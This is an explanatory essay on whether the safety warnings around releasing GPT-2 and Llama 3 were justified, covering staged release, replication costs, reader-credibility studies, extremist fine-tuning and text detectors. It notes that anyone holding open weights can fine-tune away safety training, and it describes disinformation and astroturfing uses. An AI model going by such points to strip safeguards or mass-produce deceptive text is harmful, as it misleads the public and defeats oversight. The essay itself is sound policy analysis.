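# GPT-2 and Llama 3: were the safety warnings about releasing them justified, and what happened afterwards?

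## The two release decisions and the terms needed to judge them

GPT-2 and Llama 3 are language models, programs that write text, and their developers took opposite approaches to releasing them. OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory, announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, citing possible misuse. It released the larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. Meta, the owner of Facebook, published the first two Llama 3 models for anyone to download in April 2024 and added the largest, with 405 billion parameters, in July. It never withheld Llama 3 on safety grounds. The warnings about Llama 3 came from people outside Meta, while OpenAI itself issued the warning about GPT-2.

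OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI gave researchers a much smaller model, code for generating text with it, and a technical paper, but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". By May it had adopted what it called staged release, which means publishing a family of models from smallest to largest over time, with a review between steps. It gave selected partners in AI and security research early access to the two largest versions. When it released the full model on 5 November, the press label "too dangerous to release" was well established, as the headline of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) shows. In February,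 OpenAI had used the milder phrase "concerns about malicious applications".

Meta moved faster than OpenAI had and gave away more. On 18 April 2024 it released Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each in a raw version and a version trained to follow instructions. Models with over 400 billion parameters were still in training (Meta, 2024). Llama 3.1 followed on 23 July. The programmer Simon Willison remarked in *Introducing Llama 3.1* that people had been waiting for one large model, but Meta had also improved the two smaller ones. The largest Llama model has more than 250 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2.

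The GPT-2 dates and sizes below match the timeline in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which OpenAI updated for the final release.

| Date | Model | Parameters | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2, small | 124 million | Weights, text-generating code, paper |
| May 2019 | GPT-2, medium | 355 million | Weights, sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text |
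| August 2019 | GPT-2, large | 774 million | Weights, first version of the report on social impacts |
| 5 November 2019 | GPT-2, full | 1.5 billion | Weights, code, updated report |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 | 8 and 70 billion | Weights, raw and instruction-trained |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | Weights, raw and instruction-trained; paper; safety tools |

Older accounts give the three smaller GPT-2 models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. OpenAI later explained on its code page that these counts "were wrong due to an error", and its August 2019 post gives the corrected figures for the same, unchanged models.

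### Why Meta can seem to have held Llama 3 back

In April 2024 Meta had not promised to publish its largest model. Goldman (2024) reported in *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model* that the company would decide after safety testing whether and how to release it. Her article first said that Meta had already decided to publish, but Fortune corrected it the same day. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, similarly told the Dwarkesh Podcast, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He said Meta would keep a model closed if it changed qualitatively and Meta felt that opening it was not responsible.

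So withholding was a real possibility that spring. On 22 May an anonymous leaker known as Jimmy Apples wrote, in a post that DailyAI reproduced, "Meta plans to not open the weights for its 400B model". When a user asked Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, about this, he replied, "Patience, my blue friend. It's still being tuned". Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's Llama 3 400 Bn Might not be Open Source* quoted that reply but still treated the rumour as probably true. In July The Decoder's *Meta launches largest Llama model complete with weights* reported a further claim from the same leaker, that Meta had now decided to publish the weights despite objections from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The evidence for both the plan and the reversal comes from one anonymous account. But Meta did release the weights. Its *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly*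 (2024) announced the 405-billion-parameter model, with weights, on 23 July.

In the same month, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta had separately decided not to offer its coming multimodal models, which handle images, audio and video as well as text, to customers in the European Union. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The dispute was about privacy law, not safety. Regulators had ordered Meta in June to pause training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, and the question was whether the EU's data protection rules allowed that training. Meta still planned to launch the multimodal models in Britain, which has a nearly identical law, and to offer the large text-only Llama 3 in the EU. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the restriction is in the use policies of Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, and people in the EU may still use products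 built on those models. In July 2024 Meta also had experimental versions of Llama 3 that worked with images, video and speech, but it did not release them because they were unfinished.

### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model predicts what comes next in a piece of text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. To write a paragraph, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. It calculates each prediction using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts with useless values for these numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to predict the real text better. The final values are the model's weights. Within one family of models, those with more parameters usually write better.

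The Decoder called a model without its weights an "empty shell", a design for a calculation with none of the numbers filled in. The weights are also the expensive part. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), using 16,000 graphics processors at once. Anyone can download the weights without paying for that training. At two bytes per weight, the 405-billion-weight model takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive, but running it takes far more hardware than most people own. Willison expected the much smaller 8-billion-weight model to run on ordinary consumer machines, and he had already run a 70-billion-weight model on an Apple computer with 64 gigabytes of memory.

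Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This costs a tiny fraction of the original training. In its first announcement, OpenAI described fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it could write new ones for a chosen product category and star rating. A shop could use this technique to test its software, and a seller could use it to produce fake customer reviews in bulk.

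Safety training is also a form of fine-tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, divides the development of a modern model into pre-training, the long stage of predicting text, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Meta ran several rounds of post-training for Llama 3.1. In each round, it trained the model to imitate example answers, then trained it on comparisons between better and worse answers, with human feedback as part of the process. Developers use such methods to make a model refuse certain requests, such as one for help planning a violent attack. OpenAI released GPT-2 as a plain text predictor and warned users that its samples were unfiltered and might be offensive.

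Safety training adjusts a model's weights, so anyone with the weights can adjust them again. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, made this point to Zuckerberg and added that safety fine-tuning is often superficial. "That's true," Zuckerberg replied. He expected most people to use the model as released and some people acting in bad faith to try to remove its protections. But he argued that concentrating AI in a few hands might be just as dangerous.

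A developer also cannot recall weights it has released. It can take down its own copy, change the licence or release a safer version, but other people's copies will keep working. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests, so the developer can log use, limit how much anyone generates, fix a fault for everybody at once, or close an account. Meta pulled the public demonstration of an earlier model, Galactica, within three days of launch. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how people used a Microsoft image generator to make nude pictures of Taylor Swift, and Microsoft quickly fixed the tool. That fix would not have worked on an open model, because malicious users can remove the guardrails from their own copies. Narayanan and Kapoor still defend the open release of language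 models, and found very little evidence that it adds danger.

Meta released Llama 3 in two ways. It ran the model on its own servers as the assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram, which it could switch off at any time, and it published the weights, which it could not undo. A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later. This is an argument for waiting, but only if the delay has few drawbacks and somebody uses the time to learn something.

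### The options between closed and open

Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report at OpenAI and later moved to the AI company Hugging Face, set out the choices in order. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access:

- Fully closed. Nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. DeepMind's Gopher was closed in this way, though DeepMind did announce it.
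- Gradual or staged, with GPT-2 as the standard example.
- Hosted, where people type into a web page or chat program and get an answer. ChatGPT began like this.
- Cloud or API access, where programmers connect their own software to the developer's servers. OpenAI released GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in this form, and some such services let customers fine-tune the model without ever receiving its weights.
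- Downloadable, where the public gets the weights but not every other component, such as the training data.
- Fully open, with data, code and documentation as well. The BLOOM model, built by more than a thousand volunteer and academic researchers, is one of her examples.

The further down the list a system is, the more thoroughly outsiders can study it and the less the developer can control it. Solaiman does not treat closed systems as safe by default, because they leave power with a few rich companies and make independent audits harder. The steps are also not fully separate. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Even a hosted model is open to some attacks from people who can only send it questions.

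Staged release fits this sequence a little awkwardly because it describes a schedule, while the other five describe what people can do with a model on a given day. In February 2019, people could download the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version was closed. Solaiman and colleagues mention a secure interface through which some partners could sample text from the larger models, but OpenAI offered the public no hosted version of them and framed its choice as publishing the weights or waiting.

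Meta calls Llama 3 open source, and most of the press followed. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of the term, and Goldman noted that Meta disclosed little about the training data. "Open-weight" is more accurate. It means that anyone can download the weights, whether or not the licence and the data are open.

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, another group can replicate the model, which means training one of similar ability from scratch. A published paper makes this easier. OpenAI acknowledged when it first announced GPT-2 that some researchers could already reproduce its results. It hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give time for discussion.

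### Two questions about each decision

Asking whether OpenAI or Meta was right can mean asking whether the decision was justified at the time or whether events bore it out. A decision was justified at the time if it was reasonable given what the decision-makers knew or could have found out. Events bore it out if it had better results than the alternative would have had. Suppose a headteacher closes a school because heavy snow is forecast, but the snow misses the town and the children lose a day of lessons for nothing. Closing the school was justified at the time, but events did not bear it out.

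The school is an easier case than a language model because the head's decision doesn't affect whether it snows, whereas publishing or delaying a model changes what people do next. If little harm followed a staged release, the model may have been harmless all along, or the delay may have helped prevent harm. The record after November 2019 also cannot be used to judge whether OpenAI was reasonable in February, because OpenAI did not have it then. Careful testing before a release would count as evidence that Meta acted reasonably, but it would not cancel any harm that came later.

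Both questions need a baseline of what people could already do with existing models and tools. The risk a release adds to that baseline is called marginal risk. For example, a model that explains how to write a scam email adds little risk if a search engine already does it as well. Uplift comes closest to measuring this directly. It is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other tools. Meta made this kind of comparison before publishing the 405-billion-parameter model, using the internet as the alternative.

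The warnings and the release decisions also need to be judged separately. A warning that a model could help criminals may be sound even if publishing the model was the better choice, because that choice depends on benefits as well as risks. In 2019 OpenAI both gave the warning about GPT-2 and acted on it. In 2024 outsiders gave the warning about Llama 3 and Meta decided whether to release it, so the critics could have been right about the danger even if Meta was right to publish.

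## Why OpenAI held back GPT-2 in February 2019

OpenAI built GPT-2 by scaling up its earlier model, GPT, to more than ten times the parameters and training data. The training text came from 8 million web pages. To exclude low-quality pages, OpenAI used only those linked from Reddit posts that had earned at least three points from other users. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a sentence or two of text in the same style for a page or more.

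The best-known sample in the announcement starts from a human-written prompt about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 turned this into a news story with invented quotations and an invented biologist called Jorge Pérez. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, had worked on dialogue programs, and in late 2016 he had searched his own model's output for a single plausible sentence. He wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that he would have been moderately impressed if GPT-2 had just kept Pérez's name consistent to the end.

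That story reportedly took ten attempts. OpenAI said that about half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but that the model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. It sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason, or described fires burning under water.

OpenAI also ran GPT-2 on standard tests without training it for any of them. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to when only common sense can settle it, as in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". GPT-2 got 70.7% right, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and a human score above 92%. LAMBADA tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage from clues several sentences back. GPT-2 scored 63.2%, compared with a previous record of 59.2% and a human score above 95%.

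GPT-2's advance on LAMBADA looks far bigger when measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. (Formally, it is *e* raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct word.) GPT-2's perplexity was 8.6, the previous record was 99, and people score between 1 and 2. But on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 only improved the record from 18.3 to 17.48, and one researcher joked on Twitter that a gain of 0.8 had apparently made it dangerous.

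Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered such jokes in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He pointed out that GPT-2 had beaten the WikiText record of Transformer-XL, a Google model trained specifically on that collection, without any such training. He also noted that nobody had a LAMBADA perplexity for Transformer-XL, so the improvement from 99 may partly reflect a lack of recent competition. GPT-2 was well behind specialised systems at summarising, translating and answering questions. Its novelty was its ability to write long, coherent text, and this ability was what worried OpenAI.

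### What OpenAI withheld and what it feared

Besides the weights of the three larger versions, OpenAI kept back the training data and training code, though it did publish hundreds of unselected samples. It listed four malicious uses that it could imagine for systems like GPT-2:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- mass-producing abusive or fake posts for social media
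- mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money

OpenAI gave each possible misuse one line. It also listed good uses, including writing assistants and better translation. It promised to publicly discuss its experiment with a limited release again in six months.

OpenAI had been moving towards this decision for about a year. In early 2018, OpenAI staff and academics published a report on malicious uses of AI, in which they asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing. In its charter, written soon afterwards, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. Toby Shevlane, then a doctoral student at Oxford, later interviewed people involved. A senior member of OpenAI, called Cameron in Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, said that colleagues who tried the model during 2018 told him not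 to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, he used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good the model had become.

Cameron gave two other motives. Withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing", meant to show that a laboratory could depart from the default of publishing everything. OpenAI was also in a hurry to shape the discussion before Google released similar models. In January 2019, a Google team had mentioned realistic long articles among the exciting applications of Transformer-XL, and Cameron expected Google to release such models in the ordinary way.

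### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

The word "dangerous" came from the press and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. Before the announcement, OpenAI had emailed information to selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, and had let some of them try the model. Their stories came out together on 14 February. *Wired* called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and *The Guardian* told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse.

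By the next day, a newspaper was reporting that OpenAI itself had called the software too dangerous to make public (Cockburn, 2019, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*). But the article quoted only milder statements from OpenAI's announcement, about "concerns" that people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text. TechRadar ran nearly the same headline, *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called such a headline "overwrought" in an essay on GPT-2.

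OpenAI denied having meant that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release". According to The Next Web, it said on the record that it did not know the model to be dangerous but was not completely sure it was safe, and that its concerns were about text generators in general. The Next Web still partly blamed OpenAI, because half of its email to journalists was about GPT-2 and the other half was about the ethics of releasing AI models. That seems fair. When a laboratory announces a model, lists the crimes it might assist and declines to publish it, an editor could easily exaggerate this to "too dangerous to release" without malice.

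### The argument for withholding

OpenAI's case had four premises, which it did not set out separately:

1. Models like GPT-2 make it cheaper to deceive people with text.
2. Few groups can copy the full model soon, so withholding the weights will keep it scarce for a while.
3. Researchers, governments and the public can use that time to prepare.
4. Later models will carry greater risks, so developers should practise restraint before they need it.

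Together, the first three reasons are a case for withholding GPT-2 in particular. The need for practice would be a reason to withhold it even if it turned out to be harmless. Much of the quarrel in 2019 came from confusing these two arguments. Critics asked for proof that GPT-2 was dangerous, while people at OpenAI were partly thinking about models that didn't exist yet.

### Whether GPT-2 made deception cheaper

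There was little evidence for the misuses OpenAI named. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks rather than anything like a rigorous risk assessment. OpenAI had not reported testing whether readers believed GPT-2's stories, or comparing the cost of generating them with the cost of paying people to write them.

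Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, thought OpenAI's samples were evidence against the danger. In his article there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, he pointed out that the unicorns in one sample story have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He also argued that unicorns were a convenient subject, because nonsense is harder to notice in a story that starts out nonsensical. He judged that nobody could directly misuse any of the samples OpenAI had shown. One of GPT-2's creators then pointed out that he had linked to the wrong page of raw samples, and he added a correction that slightly weakened his evidence, saying that the raw samples were much closer in quality to the hand-picked ones.

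Zelikman replied that deception doesn't need long or consistent text. He worried most about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support for a cause. People had flooded an American regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, but the near-identical wording gave the comments away. Human writers can vary the wording, but they are slow and expensive. GPT-2 could produce any number of short, varied comments in support of anything. He thought fake news had never needed to be coherent, because it only had to roughly repeat the headline's claim.

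Zelikman's argument answers the complaint about horns well. At OpenAI's success rate, someone who wanted a hundred passable stories about Brexit would need to generate about two hundred and discard half, and reading is much quicker than writing. But if short comments were the main danger, the small model that OpenAI had already published might have been good enough to write them, and Zelikman did not compare it with the larger one.

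Zhang's broader objection would hold even for a much better model. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but knowing about photo editing makes people doubt a picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew it was possible. Zhang therefore argued that the best protection against a deceptive technology is to make it as widely known as possible.

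Zelikman doubted that scepticism would work as well for writing. People mostly use pictures to confirm what others have told them in words. If readers could no longer assume that a comment came from a person, websites might have to verify everyone's identity, or people might retreat into small groups of those they already trusted. Lowe added that people are swayed by how many others seem to share an opinion, even when the opinion makes little sense. Zhang's argument works better for a single forged article than for a large number of fake comments, because a reader who knows that fake comments exist still can't tell which of five hundred are fake.

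### How soon others could copy it

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of training a copy of GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). The original GPT had taken eight graphics processors one month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed eighty processors for a month. A server with eight processors rented for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost about $50,000. He doubled this to $100,000 to allow for mistakes. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy eight processors and train the model for around $20,000.

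Shevlane later estimated the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000, while researchers at the software company Salesforce estimated it at $250,000. A medium-sized company or a government could have afforded any of these sums. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, in a blog post that Zeus News reproduced, expected a similar advance from any of tens of equally strong laboratories within a month or two. He asked what OpenAI could achieve by withholding a model so close to everyone else's work.

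A commenter on Lipton's post pointed out that OpenAI had claimed only to be limiting who copied GPT-2 at first. Lipton replied that trying to address an objection doesn't mean answering it convincingly. Howard, however, counted the "breathing room" from a delay of a few months as a real benefit. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had publicly released a full-size model.

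It was harder to say whom a price of $100,000 would stop. Howard thought the most serious threat was a foreign government trying to swing an election, and a government could pay that much. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, said in a panel discussion reported by VentureBeat that withholding the model would do little against malicious groups but would hurt the students and academics with the fewest resources. Zelikman accepted that those with the most to gain from the model were often the best able to build their own.

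Lowe noted that states already employed thousands of people to write biased comments. He worried that a good text generator would let groups that couldn't afford this run large campaigns too. Withholding the model might well delay a small gang of fraudsters. The value of withholding it therefore depended on whether one feared governments or amateurs, and OpenAI's list of misuses covered both.

### Whether a delay would help anyone prepare

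OpenAI called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing. EFF thought the comparison was useless because nobody can issue a fix for believable fake news, and OpenAI had given no date for a full release. EFF added that waiting would only increase the risk, because powerful institutions would build their own versions while the public still had little idea what such models could do.

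Howard used the same comparison to defend OpenAI. In security, a zero-day is an attack that arrives before anyone has had a chance to prepare, and he did not want AI researchers to treat zero-days as acceptable. He had been warning about language models for some time, but found that people took the problem seriously only once OpenAI showed them what was possible. On this view, people prepare mostly by learning that the technology exists, and they can learn that from a demonstration without having the weights.

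The opponents were closer to OpenAI on delaying release than the tone of the argument suggests. Zhang accepted that a small delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology. If OpenAI thought GPT-2 was one, he wanted it to commit to a release date in the near future. Zelikman would have supported a delay of a fixed number of months if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in that time. He didn't, and he also thought that refusing outright to release the model would get more attention.

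Many critics said that defenders needed the model itself. Howard saw no practical defence against automated disinformation except using the same tools to identify it and push back. One person MIT Technology Review interviewed that August called models like GPT-2 the best available tools for spotting text they had written. Rowan Zellers, who led work on a rival model, Grover, told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it".

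Some researchers thought this was wishful thinking. One of Shevlane's interviewees said that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons. Shevlane pointed out that a detector protects nobody until websites agree to pay for it and run it on everything their users write. He added that models might eventually imitate people so well that no detector could catch them.

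Even if the defenders were right, only researchers needed access to the full model. The EFF asked OpenAI to give it at least to academics, and Zelikman, who defended OpenAI, suggested sharing it with non-profit institutions under contract. VentureBeat reported that Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell of OpenAI said they had considered something similar for vetted researchers. OpenAI announced partnerships in May, but it could have arranged at least a few before February, since it had found time to arrange access for journalists.

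### Practising on a low-stakes model

Cameron told Shevlane that if OpenAI did not start changing publication habits early, "when it will seem like a big joke", the field would not be ready five years later. Zelikman, from outside OpenAI, made nearly the same argument. He called GPT-2 a "good toy example" and thought researchers should form their expectations on a case with limited consequences before they faced a harder one. Most of the objections to the other premises do not undermine this one, because practising caution is useful even if the model is not dangerous, although people will complain if they are allowed to believe that it is.

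Many people believed OpenAI's real purpose was publicity. François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, was among those who called the announcement a publicity stunt, and Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using danger as clickbait. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew had. Lipton thought OpenAI's worries might be sincere, but he also thought it had a history of promoting immature work by stressing the risks to humanity. According to Fortune (2025), many academics at the time found OpenAI's claims about the danger "overblown or disingenuous".

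Lowe replied that nobody outside could know OpenAI's motives. He admitted that attention brings a non-profit donations, but he knew some of the people involved and believed them. Shevlane's interviews partly support Lowe. Cameron said that OpenAI had expected the reaction to be awful, though he said this afterwards and had an interest in saying it. Shevlane also noted that a laboratory cannot warn of a new risk from a model without claiming that the model can do something new, which rival researchers will hear as a demand for credit.

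Withholding GPT-2 could have been sensible even if OpenAI did it for attention, but the motive affected how well the drill worked. Lipton wanted a serious public discussion of malicious uses and thought a publicity campaign was the wrong way to start one. The Next Web found that the debate had shifted to the headlines and away from how to detect fake text or when to publish.

EFF feared that if a respected non-profit could withhold a model by naming some risks, a company that only wanted to keep its advantage could do the same. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their models secret, and EFF thought an open research culture was one of the few pressures on them to publish. Google had published BERT, another language model, less than six months earlier, and other researchers were already building a great deal of work on it. Zhang added that other researchers can't check a laboratory's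 claims about a model they don't have.

EFF correctly understood that OpenAI was trying to weaken the habit of automatic publication, and objected to it. A firm rule about when to withhold, with outside reviewers and a deadline, would have reduced the risk of companies using safety as an excuse. OpenAI had no such rule in February. It offered an email address for comments, but Lowe wanted the discussion to happen in public.

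### What people could have known in February 2019

The cost of copying GPT-2 was easy to estimate. Howard did so in a day from published prices, and OpenAI knew what its own training had cost. OpenAI could therefore tell that withholding the model would delay others by months at most, and that a determined government would not need its help to copy it.

Nobody knew whether GPT-2's text would fool readers, but OpenAI could have investigated. Its staff had been trying out versions of the model since 2018. They could have shown a few hundred people a mix of real and generated news stories without much difficulty, and OpenAI's research partners did test readers later in 2019. In April, two months after the announcement, a colleague alarmed Cameron by telling him they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about release.

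Nobody could have known how many people would want to misuse GPT-2, or whether they would find it better than templates and cheap human labour. Earlier disinformation campaigns showed only that there was demand for fake text. Brundage and Askell said OpenAI was being cautious because it was not highly confident that people would use GPT-2 for more good than harm. Few laboratories would have published much if they had applied that standard to everything. But OpenAI could not take the weights back once it released them, which was a decent reason to wait a few months when the evidence was so poor.

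So a short delay was justified at the time. A delay with no end date and no arrangement for outside researchers was much harder to justify, and OpenAI knew enough in February to provide both. Informed outsiders were less sure about the decision than headline writers were. Howard, who had argued for release, wrote "Frankly, I don't know", and Lowe found it hard to say whether GPT-2 deserved this much caution. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, reconsidered the decision in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He compared it to an investor's problem of being right about the future but wrong about the timing.

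## What OpenAI and others learned during the nine months of staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it had no schedule for publishing the larger versions, and the release looked at first to Shevlane like a partial one. In May, OpenAI switched to a staged release so that it could see what people did with each size before deciding about the next. How well that worked depends on what OpenAI learned in the nine months and how long other people actually went without access to the full model.

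### The reasons for each step

OpenAI released only the 124-million-parameter model in February for fear of misuse, then added the 355-million-parameter model in May. It also published text generated by all four sizes of the model and a simple program for detecting such text, so researchers could practise recognising the full model's writing without having the model. By then OpenAI had been monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues report that people there had discussed misusing GPT-2, but that this had declined by mid-May.

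The August release of the 774-million-parameter model is harder to explain from OpenAI's own findings. OpenAI reported that detectors were not yet good enough and that readers found GPT-2's news stories almost as convincing as real ones, which made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". But according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI had found several useful applications and no attempts at malicious use, and it judged that releasing the model would do more good than harm. One programmer had used GPT-2 to build a tool that completed lines of code, and the software company Grammarly had published a paper on using it to correct grammar. OpenAI planned to publish the full model in a few months, but said that misuse of the August model or a finding from a research partner could change that.

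In November OpenAI released the full model, arguing that readers found its output only slightly more convincing than that of the model already public, and that there was still no strong evidence of misuse. It also hoped the weights would help researchers detect the model's output. Other groups had released larger models since August, so withholding the full model no longer kept much from anyone. OpenAI stuck to its schedule anyway, to give later developers an example of a complete staged release.

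The staged release is an incomplete example because OpenAI did not say in either August or November what result would have stopped it from going ahead. Without a threshold fixed in advance, a developer can find a reason to proceed in almost any result. In August, OpenAI went ahead despite findings that it described as reasons for caution.

OpenAI gave some outside researchers the access that critics had asked for in February. Four institutions studied the larger models under contract: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Each could use the models only for research OpenAI had approved, and had to report its progress every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that these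 terms took extensive negotiation. They suggested that developers could instead vet researchers once and give them several models on the same terms.

### Whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain ran two studies of whether GPT-2 could fool readers. In the first, three sizes of GPT-2 each wrote twenty continuations of a real New York Times article from its first one or two paragraphs, and the researchers picked the three or four most readable from each set. Readers judged the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger models' stories credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rating for real Times articles. In its August announcement, OpenAI reported a slightly wider gap for one group of readers, with 72% for GPT-2 and 83% for the Times.

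Picking the best stories by hand is fairly close to what a small disinformation team would do, since someone on the team would choose what to post, but it is much less like mass-produced spam. Hand-picking also hides differences between the models, because even a model that usually writes badly may produce three good stories in twenty.

In the follow-up, nobody hand-picked the stories. OpenAI generated 300 with each of the three models, each from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar text. Kreps and McCain then recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and shifted the total to a scale from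 1 to 10.

| Model | Mean credibility, out of 10 | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 | 0.19 |

A score of 6.91 means that readers gave the full model's stories just under 3 out of 4 on each question. Many said they couldn't follow the stories' logic, and one complained that his described two long and bitter nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. A number suspected fake news, but none indicated that they thought a machine had written what they read.

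Kreps and McCain also found that people tended to explain away errors. Readers who noticed an inaccuracy or a missing source still called the story credible because it seemed plausible. This supports Zelikman's view that a fake story doesn't have to be consistent to work.

The small gap between the 774-million-parameter model and the full model was an argument for release, because it suggested that most of any risk the full model posed already existed. Anyone had been able to download the smaller model since August. Someone already using it to write fake news would gain 0.19 points by switching to the full model, a difference too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

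That reasoning is sound for the November decision, but it would be a bad rule for a series of releases. Each step can look small next to the one before it, and many small steps can add up to a large one. The largest gain Kreps and McCain measured was from 355 to 774 million parameters, and their write-up of the automated study is dated October, two months after OpenAI released the larger model.

Averages may also understate the quality a user could get by picking the best outputs. The full model's stories earned 19 perfect scores from 200 readers, and the 774-million-parameter model's earned 14. This is consistent with the full model's best stories being better, though a difference of five readers could easily be luck.

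The studies covered only one of the misuses that OpenAI had named. In *Import AI 375* (2024), a later essay on the decision, Clark admitted that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to justify each of its warnings. For instance, it had predicted that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others online, but had not tested that prediction. Clark thought the news study had helped because it gave the discussion some factual basis.

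### Whether extremists could adapt it

The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied a danger specific to releasing the weights. Its researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies: white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism. Each copy reproduced the vocabulary and themes of its sources, and software that groups texts by topic could largely separate their output. Some of the white supremacist material set out opposing arguments in order to rebut them, and the copy trained on it sometimes produced text arguing the opponents' side.

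The researchers worried mainly about volume. Extremists who want to flood the comments under a popular video need a lot of text that is roughly on topic, and what it says may not matter much. The study showed that GPT-2 could supply such text, but not that the text would persuade or recruit anyone. The researchers were still planning a survey on whether people could tell it from genuine extremist writing. OpenAI listed the result among its November findings as evidence that people could adapt GPT-2 for misuse, but still released the full model. Anyone could already fine-tune the three smaller versions.

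### Whether software could detect its text

Releasing GPT-2 would be less risky if websites could reliably recognise its writing. In May, OpenAI published a simple detector based on how often words and pairs of words appeared. OpenAI tested it on an even mix of human and generated text, where guessing would score 50%. The detector was right 88% of the time when the generated text came from the smallest model, but only 74% when it came from the full model. Larger models imitate human word choice more closely, so their text is harder to detect from word frequencies.

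Users could make the text easier or harder to detect by changing how the model picked each word. When OpenAI limited the full model to the 40 most likely options for each word, the same detector was right 93% of the time. Its accuracy dropped to 76% when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews.

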